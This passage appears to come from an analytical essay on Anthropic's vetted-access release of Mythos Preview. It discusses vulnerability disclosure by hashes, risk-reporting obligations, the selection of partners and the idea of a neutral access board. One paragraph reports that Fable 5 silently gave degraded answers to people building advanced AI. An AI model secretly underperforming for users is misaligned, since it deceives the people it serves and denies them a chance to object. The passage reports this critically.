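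In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the GPT-2 decision was a general precaution about unknown effects, whereas Mythos would have given attackers a large supply of specific, usable flaws. The evidence mostly supports this, though an accurate warning can also be good publicity. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, and the flaws in Firefox and OpenBSD were real. Schneier has a point about simpler flaws, since Anthropic argued in June that much weaker models could find the ones in Amazon's report.

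Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic can't describe open flaws without helping attackers, so for open-source software it publishes a hash of each one, a fingerprint computed from the details. Once the flaw is public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic has not altered its account. The record was incomplete at first. The security company VulnCheck noticed that nearly three weeks after the launch, it showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. It also omitted a flaw that Anthropic had already publicised, though the November version includes it. The record does not cover what partners found in their own software, so the public still has to trust Anthropic about those 10,000 flaws.

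Another critique, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company's own safety policy required it to publish an analysis of the model's risks on release, and that partners had the model before the analysis appeared. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date, but it announced that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If vetted access does not count as a release, a developer can expose dozens of organisations to a model before the public learns anything about its risks.

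Vetted access also lets the developer decide who is protected first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, while Lindner expected smaller firms to struggle most against attackers using AI. Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose partners whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations added in June could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose patches also protect small firms, but a weaker one for giving a bank early access to protect its own systems, since its competitors' customers gain nothing.

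The developer may also be tempted to use restrictions for its own benefit. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, at launch, silently gave worse answers to people trying to build advanced AI. Users could not object to this limit while they didn't know about it. After an outcry, Anthropic kept a restriction on such requests but promised to tell users whenever it applied. There may be a safety case for slowing down this work, but Anthropic's competitors do the same work, so the restriction could also benefit Anthropic.

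*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed addressing this conflict of interest by having a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors could then report unflattering findings without fear that the developer would exclude them. A board could also admit people who want to break the safeguards, whom a developer has less reason to invite. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, but in December it was still deciding for itself which applicants to approve.
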